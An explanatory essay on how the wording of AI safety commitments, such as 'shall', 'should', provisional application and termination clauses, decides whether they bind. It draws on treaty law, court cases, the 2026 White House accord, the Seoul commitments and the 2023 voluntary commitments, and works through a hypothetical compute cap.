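The word "will" can be ambiguous about whether a commitment is binding. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the foreign-investment committee CFIUS, recommends "will" or "shall" for a real duty. In a British memorandum, "will" is the standard verb for something that does not bind, so an American and a British lawyer could both approve "each side will cap training runs" but understand it differently. It is safer to write "shall" for a duty and "intends to" for a non-binding intention, and safer still to add a sentence stating whether the text creates legal obligations.

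Recent declarations on AI show that a text can contain many statements without imposing a duty. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's foreign ministry, "the undersigned" "affirm" a shared vision, "share the view" that AI needs trusted collaboration, and "express our desire" to pursue an approach that promotes entrepreneurship. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a US-led text on AI supply chains, governments "recognize" several facts and "believe" a prediction about economic growth. They also affirm a "shared commitment" to prosperity, so even a stated "commitment" may not require anyone to do anything.

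### Preambles and "without prejudice" clauses

The preamble, the "recognising" and "recalling" clauses at the start of a treaty, normally creates no duties, but under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention it is part of the context that a reader must use to interpret the rest. Suppose A and B's preamble says that very large training runs may produce dangerous capabilities. If A later lets developer X split one large run into two and merge the results, B can cite the preamble to argue that A has defeated the purpose of the cap. B's argument would be weaker if the preamble mentioned only electricity use.

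A "without prejudice" clause limits what others can infer from a commitment. It is particularly useful in a provisional commitment, since a party may accept a temporary rule only if it can still oppose that rule in the final text. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) encourages states with a disputed maritime boundary to make practical arrangements while they negotiate, and provides that these are "without prejudice to the final delimitation". A and B could similarly state that the cap is without prejudice to either side's position on whether a permanent treaty should measure computing power at all. In English court practice, the phrase instead marks settlement talks that neither side can later use as evidence, so a drafter who writes only "without prejudice" at the top of a page may invoke that meaning by mistake.

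### What courts look at, whatever the label

Courts look beyond the verb and the title to decide whether a text binds. The International Court of Justice explained its approach in the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* case (1978). The prime ministers of Greece and Turkey had met in Brussels in May 1975 and released a joint communiqué to the press, which neither had signed. In it, they "decided" that the Court "should" resolve their dispute over the seabed. The French version uses *doivent*, which is closer to "must". Greece then brought the case alone, relying on the communiqué as Turkey's consent.

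The court knew of no rule that prevents a communiqué from being a binding agreement, so it looked at the terms of this one and the circumstances in which the prime ministers drew it up. Before and after the Brussels meeting, the two governments had discussed negotiating a special agreement to submit the case jointly. The court concluded that the communiqué was not an immediate and unqualified commitment to let either side sue on its own, so it had no jurisdiction.

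In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), by contrast, the court held that the minutes of a meeting were binding. The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed them in Doha in December 1990. The minutes reaffirmed earlier agreements, gave the Saudi king until the following May to mediate a territorial dispute, and allowed "the parties" to go to the court after that. The court reasoned that the minutes did more than record a discussion because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted, some of which took effect at once. Bahrain's minister had signed that list, so the court saw no need to ask what he had privately intended. Qatar and Bahrain then argued over whether "the parties" could go to court separately or only together, and in 1995 the court held that either could go alone.

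Taken together, the two cases suggest what to check in any text between states:

- Do the parties list things they will do, or do they summarise a conversation?
- Does anything take effect immediately, or does the text depend on a further agreement?
- Who signed it?
- What did the parties write to each other before and after?

Expressing willingness to negotiate rarely creates a binding obligation. In *Bolivia v. Chile* (2018), the International Court of Justice examined decades of Chilean statements of willingness to negotiate Bolivia's access to the sea and found that Chile had no obligation to do so.

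Companies face a similar question under national law. In January 1984 the oil company Pennzoil and the owners of Getty Oil announced an "agreement in principle" in a press release, subject to a final merger agreement. Texaco took the phrase to be provisional and bought Getty instead. A Texas jury found that Getty's side had already bound itself to Pennzoil and awarded $10.5 billion against Texaco for interfering. In 1987 an appeals court upheld most of the award, noting that the press release was worded in indicative rather than hypothetical terms. If a developer announces an agreement with a rival or a government lab but does not intend to be bound before a final contract, it should say so explicitly.

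### The White House accord, sentence by sentence

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with six technology executives: Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Musk (xAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Hindustan Times reports that the accord is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and that Trump called it "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

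The table below grades the accord's sentences in order. "Duty" means that the signatories worded the sentence as a promise to act, whether or not a court could enforce it.

| Sentence | Key words | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Each company is responsible for its own technology | "we believe every company is responsible" | Description (belief) |
| Responsibility begins with good internal processes | "This starts with every company" | Description |
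| Four layers of controls and audits | "we believe each company should implement" | Aim |
| The layers will inspire confidence in the technology | "will give" | Description (prediction) |
| Meetings on standards and best practices | "will meet regularly" | Duty |
| The steps may later become law | "it may make sense to codify" | Description (possibility) |
| The controls are critical to a safe future | "we believe" | Description (belief) |
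| The companies' own position, in the same closing sentence | "each of our companies are committed to doing this" | Duty, though open to dispute |

The accord consists mainly of four layers. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure they do not hack into other systems. It should have an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to test them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and ensure problems are fixed. Each item starts with a firm verb, such as "implement" or "designate", but all of them depend on the words "we believe each company should". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, a syndicated story, omits those words and says that companies "are required to" implement the first layer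 and that the document "mandates" the fourth. The story also calls the accord a voluntary commitment to self-regulation, which is hard to reconcile with those verbs.

Martin finds it revealing that the companies used "will" for their meetings and "should" for their safety controls. He is right about the contrast, although "will" also appears as a forecast in the sentence on confidence. The promise to meet is still weak, because "regularly" could mean every week or every two years, and two companies could meet for a decade without establishing a standard.

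The closing sentence is the hardest to interpret. The signatories say that the controls are critical whether or not anyone requires them, and that each of their companies is "committed to doing this". One could read those words as describing an attitude, like a company's claim to be "committed to excellence". Yeni Şafak read them as committing the companies to adopt the framework, and the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* also treats the measures as commitments of the participating companies.

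The second reading is better. "This" refers to implementing the four layers, which the signatories had just listed, and "regardless" removes the excuse that no law requires them. Zuckerberg seems to have understood it that way too. The day after the signing, he posted that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to implementing" the controls and audits, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The clause therefore turns much of the earlier "should" into a promise by the six companies, and it is the one a consumer protection agency would probably quote. But it has no date and adds no detail to the layers.

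Trump's signature adds little to the accord's duties. No sentence assigns the government a task, and "our companies" cannot sensibly include the United States. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* criticizes the accord for leaving the industry still not knowing when or on what grounds the government may intervene. The accord also contains no promise to slow down. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out the absence of the "pacing" that companies had called for two weeks earlier.

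### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are equally voluntary but use much firmer words. The companies "undertake" to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly and list what they "will" do. They promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

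That sentence is worded as a duty and commits companies to a real restraint, a combination the accord does not use elsewhere. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are adequate, so it can comply by setting a high threshold or by judging its safeguards optimistically. The companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

The publication deadline left much less room for interpretation. Each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. At least nine of the original 16 did: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. Some published very close to the deadline, and Amazon did so on the opening day. Several others, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing comparable. xAI published a draft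 that applied only to unspecified future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline too and finished the policy in August 2025.

The deadline was no more binding than the rest of the text, but it named a document and a date, so an outsider could check whether it was met without a court, an inspector or access to a model. It is arguable whether a draft counts as a "safety framework", and the drafters could have settled that by adding "final" or "in force".

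### How a description sets the scope

A definition imposes no duties itself, but it determines which models the duties apply to. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, and limited their commitments to such systems. If developer X releases the world's most capable model in March and developer Y releases a better one in June, X's model arguably stops being "frontier" in June, although it is as dangerous as it was in May. The commitments might never apply to a developer that always trails the leaders by six months.

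The White House's earlier *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (July 2023) had a related limit. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. They did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4.

The accord does not define "frontier models", and it refers to companies "training and deploying" them. The "and" might exclude a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own researchers, unless internal use counts as deployment. This matters because some of the autumn 2026 commitments concern internal use. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, starts when the company has trained a model that "advances the frontier", and someone at Anthropic has to decide which models do.

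"Super intelligence" is even less reliable as a guide to scope. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that the accord uses it to refer broadly to AI because it is Trump's preferred name for the technology. Business Standard reports that on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to use the new term where the law allows, and asked for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. OpenAI's proposal two months later used the same word for AI well beyond human ability. A company's pledge on "superintelligence" could therefore cover even a spam filter in Trump's sense, but might create no obligations for any model the company now sells in OpenAI's sense.

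The meaning of "frontier" changes with every major release, without anyone having to announce the change. A drafter can avoid most of this problem by specifying a measure and a period, for example "any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, from the day training begins until the developer deletes the model". The figure will become outdated, but everyone will be able to see that it has.

### The case for soft wording

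Soft wording can be agreed on quickly. The six companies signed less than three weeks after Amodei's essay on slowing down, while the European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. General wording may also last longer. The National Law Review argues that a requirement to have effective controls and independent testing could hold up considerably better over time than detailed rules on how to build a model. The Cato Institute similarly argues that because companies can choose their own auditors, the government does not need a licensing scheme that might slow innovation.

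Non-binding wording may also encourage candour. A company that risks a penalty for missing a target has a reason to pick an easy one, and its lawyers have a reason to remove any admission of doubt. If the company only "aims" at a target, it risks less by stating a more ambitious one and later admitting that it fell short. This is plausible, but it depends on the company reporting its failures, which non-binding texts seldom require.

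The third advantage is wider participation. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A non-binding text can also include states and companies as equals, which a treaty cannot. Six governments and ten companies initially backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, also from 2026, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies committed to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems that go wrong.

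Soft wording did not persuade everyone to sign, however. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris call when BetaKit reported on it. Microsoft endorsed the call, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* notes, but had not signed the White House accord. Companies evidently consider more than the wording when they choose which voluntary texts to support.

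Martin replies to the case for soft wording that "believe" and "should" are unfalsifiable, because nothing a signatory did could prove that its chief executive didn't believe in audits. According to Nautilus, the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky noted that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Cato Institute, by contrast, considers the industry's responsibilities "explicit and clear".

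Both sides are partly right, because the four layers contain two kinds of claim. Anyone with access to a company's records can check whether it has an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Whether its controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion, and the accord does not require it to publish the auditor's report. The signatories have since accepted dates for some of these steps, which makes the institutional claims easier to check, but whether controls are "robust" is still a matter of opinion.

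A non-binding verb weakens a commitment less than vague content does. A developer can write "we intend to keep every training run below 10^27 operations until 29 February 2028, and we will publish the size of our largest run each quarter". This wording does not legally bind the developer to stay under the limit, but after one quarter everyone will know whether it has. A binding verb helps little when the rest of the sentence is vague, as in "Each company shall act responsibly", which forbids almost nothing.

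### Two versions of the same sentence

Here is the main sentence of the invented agreement between States A and B, in a binding version:

> From 1 March 2027 to 29 February 2028, both dates included, each Party shall ensure that neither its agencies nor any person or company under its jurisdiction carries out any part of a Training Run that uses more than 10^27 Operations in total.

"Shall ensure" makes each state answerable for the result, so A cannot excuse itself by showing that it tried to stop X. "Any part" covers a run that a developer started in February. The capitalized terms are defined terms, and the definition of "Training Run" should state that fine-tuning counts and that successive runs on the same model count together. A and B would also add a final clause stating the date on which the agreement enters into force. In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the International Court of Justice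 treated a clause of that kind as a sign that a memorandum was binding.

The descriptive version could use the same number and the same dates:

> The Participants believe that developers should avoid training runs above 10^27 operations while negotiations on a permanent treaty continue, and they intend to review the matter together during the 12 months from 1 March 2027.

If X trains a model with 10^28 operations in April 2027, A has not broken any commitment. A can still believe that X should have refrained and can review the matter with B in May. A and B should add that the text creates no rights or obligations under international law, in case one of them later argues otherwise.

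The version to avoid lies between these two: "The Parties agree that training runs should not exceed 10^27 operations." "Parties" and "agree" suggest a treaty, but "agree that" can also introduce a shared opinion, and "should" supports that reading. Greece and Turkey had much the same problem after they "decided" that a court "should" settle their dispute. Negotiators like such sentences because each side can describe them differently at home.

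For developer X, acting alone, the binding sentence needs a different subject and a different place:

> X will not carry out any part of a training run that uses more than 10^27 operations in total between 1 March 2027 and 29 February 2028.

X should put that sentence in its published safety framework, because little law would enforce it in a blog post, even if it used "shall" instead of "will". But if X wrote there only that it "believes" developers should respect the cap, California would have nothing to enforce.

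## Starting before the final agreement or law exists

States usually sign a treaty some time before it binds them, because each government must first complete its domestic approval, which often means a vote in the legislature. If A and B sign their cap in February 2027 and B's legislature votes only in November, the first eight months of the 12-month term will pass without a binding limit. Under the law of treaties, states can avoid this gap through provisional application, in which they apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force.

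Provisional application works only for a finished text. A and B can provisionally apply the cap they have signed, but not the permanent treaty they are still negotiating. Developers who promise restraint before a law requires it have a harder problem. Usually nobody has drafted the law yet, so they have to write their own rules and decide when to stop following them.

### Provisional application, step by step

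Article 25 of the Vienna Convention covers provisional application in two short paragraphs, and practice now goes beyond what it covers. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) adds 12 guidelines and 50 sample clauses from real treaties. A longer version, the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto*, explains the reasoning. The guide is not binding, but the UN General Assembly (2021) took note of it and brought it to governments' attention.

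The states first have to agree to apply the treaty early. They usually do so in the treaty itself, but they can also use a separate treaty, a conference resolution, or a declaration by one state that the others accept. The Commission wants that acceptance to be express, but practice is looser. In 2013 Syria declared that it would provisionally apply the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no provision for this, and no member state objected. A and B can avoid any doubt about acceptance by including one sentence in their agreement that provides for early application.

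The parties then choose a start date and which parts will apply. Many treaties start at signature. The Arms Trade Treaty lets each state opt in early to the two articles that restrict arms transfers. A 1994 agreement on deep-seabed mining instead covered every state that had consented to its adoption at the UN, unless the state opted out. The closest precedent for a training cap may be a 1996 document that adjusted the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. The parties applied parts of it from 31 May to 15 December 1996 while they waited for every member to approve it.

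Once provisional application starts, the duties are as binding as they would be after ratification, unless the parties agree otherwise. If A lets developer X exceed the cap during this period, A is internationally responsible for the breach and cannot use its own law as an excuse. Even if A's president had no domestic authority to agree to an early start, A's consent stands unless the violation of domestic law was manifest and concerned a fundamentally important rule. The International Law Commission says provisional application is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures", but a president who wants to start quickly could easily use it that way.

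Provisional application ends when the treaty enters into force between the states concerned. A state can also end it by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Article 25 sets no notice period, so a state can often leave faster this way than under the treaty's own exit terms. Leaving does not normally cancel rights or obligations that arose during provisional application.

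### What a signature alone requires

A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification, but is not applying it provisionally, still has a lighter duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. It must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided the wait is not unduly long.

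Article 18 does not require a signatory to perform the treaty. If A has only signed the cap, it can probably let X complete a run of 1.2 × 10^27 operations, since A could still observe the limit afterwards. B would have a better argument if A encouraged its developers to complete several years' worth of large runs before the start date, because a cap would then achieve very little. The line between those cases is hard to draw, so B should not rely on Article 18 for the early months.

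A signatory can also end this duty with a letter. The United States signed the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court in December 2000. In May 2002 it wrote to the UN, saying that it did not intend to join and that its signature therefore created no legal obligations.

### GATT 1947: a stopgap that lasted 47 years

In October 1947, 23 countries finished negotiating the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a set of tariff cuts and trade rules that they expected to place under a new International Trade Organization. Eight of them, including the United States and the United Kingdom, signed a protocol to apply GATT provisionally from 1 January 1948, and the others followed. The US Congress never approved the organisation's charter, and the Truman administration stopped seeking approval in 1950. Governments kept applying GATT provisionally until the World Trade Organization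 (WTO) replaced it in 1995.

GATT was easy to join because governments had to follow many of its main rules only as far as their existing legislation allowed. As a result, some protectionist laws from before 1948 stayed exempt for decades. One was a US copyright law that restricted imports of many American authors' books printed abroad. In 1976 Congress set the restriction to expire in 1982, but it later extended the date to 1986. A GATT panel decided in 1984 that the extended restriction no longer qualified as existing legislation, so the United States lost the exemption. Another US exemption outlasted GATT 1947, and WTO rules still allow the United States to bar foreign-built ships from carrying goods between its own ports.

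A and B could end up in a similar position if their permanent treaty fails and they keep extending the cap, so they should be careful about exemptions that seem harmless for 12 months. For example, an exemption for training runs already under way on 1 March 2027 would give every developer a reason to start a very large run in February and keep adding to it.

### Yukos: a $50 billion bill under an unratified treaty

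Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy sector, in December 1994 but never ratified it. The treaty required signatories to apply it provisionally unless they made a declaration opting out, and Russia did not opt out. Between 2003 and 2006 the Russian authorities bankrupted the oil company Yukos with multi-billion-dollar tax claims. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague found that Russia had unlawfully expropriated the company and ordered it to pay the former majority shareholders more than $50 billion, as Meerdink (2025) recounts in *Dutch Supreme Court brings Yukos saga to an end*.

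Russia's main defence relied on a clause that required signatories to apply the treaty provisionally only to the extent that doing so was "not inconsistent with" their constitution, laws or regulations. Russia argued that each provision had to pass this test separately, and that Russian law did not let a private arbitrator decide a dispute about taxes. The tribunal instead applied the test to provisional application as a whole. It found that Russian law allowed a treaty to apply before ratification, so the entire treaty applied, including the clause that let investors take Russia to arbitration.

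A Dutch district court agreed with Russia and set the awards aside in April 2016. According to a case summary by the UK Supreme Court, the Hague Court of Appeal reinstated them in February 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the appeal court's ruling on the arbitration agreement in November 2021. In February 2024 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected the remaining claim, that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. On 17 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal and called its decision "a definitive end" to the dispute over the awards, AP (2025) reported. With interest, Russia owes over $65 billion, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025). The shareholders still have to find Russian state property abroad that courts will let them seize.

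Leaving did not help Russia either. In August 2009 it gave notice that it would not join the treaty. The notice ended provisional application 60 days later, but the treaty still protected existing investments for another 20 years.

A training cap would not normally give investors a right to sue, but the disputed limit is still a warning for anyone drafting one, because the phrase "to the extent consistent with domestic law" is common. The International Law Commission reproduces nine sample clauses of this general kind, including one from a 2003 West African energy protocol with almost the same wording as the Energy Charter Treaty. Governments like the phrase because it lets them sign without first checking every article against domestic law, though if they skip that check, a court may have to do it years later.

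### A start clause for States A and B

Suppose Articles 1 to 4 of the invented agreement contain the definitions, the cap and a duty to report large runs, and Article 5 allows inspections. The start clause could read:

> 1. This Agreement enters into force on the day after both Parties have notified each other in writing that they have completed their domestic procedures.
> 2. From 1 March 2027 until that day, the Parties shall apply Articles 1 to 4 provisionally. Article 5 applies only after entry into force.
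> 3. Each Party confirms that its domestic law will allow it to perform Articles 1 to 4 from 1 March 2027. Neither Party may rely on its domestic law to limit provisional application.
> 4. Provisional application ends if either Party notifies the other in writing that it does not intend to complete its domestic procedures, and in any case at the end of 29 February 2028.
> 5. This Agreement creates no rights for any person or company.

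Paragraph 3 replaces the vague limit in the Energy Charter Treaty and is the hardest to accept. If A has no legal power to stop X on 1 March, its confirmation would be false and it could be in breach within weeks. A would do better to pass a short enabling statute before signing. If it can't, it could provisionally promise only that its own agencies will respect the cap, and take on the duty to control companies at a later date.

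The fixed end date in paragraph 4 prevents provisional application from lasting for decades, as it did under GATT. Under a similar limit in the 1994 seabed agreement, provisional application would have ended in November 1998 if too few states had consented to be bound by then. As drafted, though, either state can leave on the day it sends its notice. A 60-day notice period, as in the West African protocol, would at least give B time to react before A's developers start a larger run.

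### Developers: the July 2023 commitments

For developers, the nearest equivalent to provisional application is a promise to behave in a certain way until a law requires it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made such promises at the White House in July 2023. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action".

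The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies made eight undertakings:

1. Test models through internal and external red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm. The tests should cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias.
2. Work towards sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and set up or join a forum for this.
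3. Invest in protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders.
4. Offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who find and report problems.
5. Develop and use watermarks or similar tools so that people can tell when audio or images are AI-generated.
6. Publish reports on the capabilities, limitations, safety tests and suitable uses of significant new models.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
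8. Develop advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of these promises commits a company to wait or stop, and the eighth commits it to build more. A company could keep its promise to test even if it discovered during red-teaming that its model helps people make weapons and then released it anyway.

Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those beyond the industry frontier. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the September signatories, instead compared each new model with the company's own most advanced one. Even a developer far behind the leaders therefore committed to red-team every model it released that surpassed its previous best.

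### When does "until" arrive?

Both versions state that the companies intend the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause has several gaps as an interim measure before those regulations exist.

The July text does not specify whose regulations would end the undertakings. The White House introduced it as a step towards binding obligations and referred separately to work "at home" and with allies, so the text most naturally means American regulations. But a company could argue that the EU's AI Act covers much of the same ground. It is also unclear whether a law on model testing would end all eight undertakings or only the first. And the new rules need only cover the same issues, even if they are more lenient. A weak law could therefore release a company from a stronger promise, which gives the company a reason to lobby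 for one.

The clause also does not cover a rule that takes effect and is later revoked. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the government their red-team results, a requirement that overlapped with the first two undertakings. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If the order had ended those undertakings, nothing in the text would have revived them.

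The order was probably too narrow to end the commitments, so they probably still stand. They were the companies' own promises, so a new president could not revoke them as he revoked the order. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, and state statutes such as California's SB 53 cover only some of the eight subjects. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't meet the condition either, since it is voluntary and its signatories say only that it may make sense to codify its steps later.

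Nobody in government seems responsible for the 2023 commitments any more, and the text is now in an archive of the Biden White House website. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed references to the commitments from its own site, a change that an outside watchdog group had noticed. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them. A company that still advertises the commitments while ignoring them could face an FTC complaint. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) identified this risk at the start.

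### Did the companies keep their promises?

A year after the July announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described compliance as patchy. OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, and Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be an early sign of self-replication. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said the wording was so loose that even a bounty excluding many model problems arguably complied.

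The most thorough assessment is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published by Wang, Huang and colleagues in October 2025. They scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the text of the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each indicator, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024.

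OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3% in the paper's results section but 54% in its abstract. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, well above the September group.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The results section also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% matches the individual scores. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none met all three indicators. There was evidence of sharing non-public information with the government only for OpenAI and Anthropic, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

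These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero means the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, and only the sixth undertaking required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. Some low scorers also develop few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

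High scores can mislead too. The average for watermarking was 92.2%, largely because half the companies made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. Meta earned a point for child protection because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse undetectable. A point also does not show that the commitments changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers.

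The scoring process may be the most useful evidence for a drafter. Two researchers scored every item independently and initially agreed on 75.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording. If two people who had studied the text closely could differ on a quarter of the items, a company could easily find a reading that suited it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show completion, and suggest that companies report on each one six months after making it.

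### A start clause for developer X

Developer X can avoid most of these problems in a pledge of its own:

> From 1 March 2027, X will not carry out any part of a training run that uses more than 10^27 operations in total. This commitment ends after 29 February 2028, or earlier, on the day a law of State A begins to bind X to the same or a lower limit. If that law stops binding X before 29 February 2028, the commitment resumes immediately. X will publish the size of its largest training run by 1 September 2027.

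The pledge names the legislature whose law would release X, and a law with a limit of 10^28 operations would not do so. If A provisionally applies its agreement with B but has not yet passed a statute, X's pledge continues, because A's promise to B does not bind X. If A later passes the statute and a court suspends it in October, X's pledge resumes the same day.

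## Setting the term and the conditions for ending it

States A and B set a 12-month term for their cap. They could instead have set a five-year term, kept the cap until an expert panel was satisfied, or given it no end at all. The choice determines who can end the cap. It also affects how much the cap restrains developers, because each year they can train a better model with the same number of operations.

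### The options

Few people have worked on how an agreement to limit AI should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used in training, while a few states outside it could still train fairly advanced models. He distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens the limit once the parties meet it, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he examined sets a condition for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

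A drafter has six main options:

- *A fixed date.* The cap ends on 29 February 2028 unless the parties extend it.
- *A condition.* The cap rises or ends when something happens, such as a safety method passing an agreed test.
- *A review conference.* The parties meet at set intervals and may change the cap. If they disagree, it usually stays as it is.
- *Later specification.* The cap starts now, and the parties write the condition for lifting it later.
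- *Withdrawal for extraordinary events.* The agreement continues, but a state may leave if it decides that events have endangered its supreme interests.
- *No end.* The text declares an unlimited duration or says nothing.

A treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal is hard to leave. Under Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention, the parties can end it if they all agree, but a single state can withdraw only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Article 62 adds a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks it might apply if an outside state gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. However, the exception covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating a training cap today would foresee this one.

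### How the options score

Finke judges the options by four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks the real risk, even when companies with money at stake try to meet or block it. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell when the parties have met it. *Preservation of sovereignty* is whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its assessment changes. *Precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked before. He does not score review conferences separately.

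| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
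| Later specification | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. The scores are his own judgements, and a government with other priorities could reasonably change them.

"Progress in preparedness", which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only option that scores high for accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to write such a condition. Finke considers asking an expert council to compare the likelihood of catastrophe with and without the agreement. As he words the test, the parties would end the agreement if catastrophe were substantially *less* likely with it in place. He presumably means the reverse, and the same mistake in a treaty would be hard to correct.

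Technical tests can mislead too. Finke describes one in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If A and B had made the first result a relaxation condition, they would have raised the cap too early.

Finke therefore recommends combining several options. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

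The proposal also does not settle what happens if the parties cannot agree on an extension. The drafter has to choose a default, and either choice favours one side. If the agreement lapses, a state that wants to end the cap can do so by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing to extend. A state that wants to keep the cap can likewise keep it by rejecting every condition if the agreement continues automatically.

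### Preparing for the last day

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers can also plan for it. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the term preparing to expand. Developer X, for example, could train a model up to 9.9 × 10^26 operations by February 2028, buy more chips, and resume training on 1 March. The cap would still have delayed X's larger model, but several developers could start much larger runs in the same week. Governments would then face a sudden jump in capability.

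A and B could try to ban preparation, but buying chips and hiring researchers are ordinary business, and Finke acknowledges that wider limits would be harder to enforce. It would be easier to phase out the cap, for example by doubling it every three months for a year after the main term, so that it reaches 1.6 × 10^28 before it ends. A lighter option would require developers to announce large runs for some months after the cap ends.

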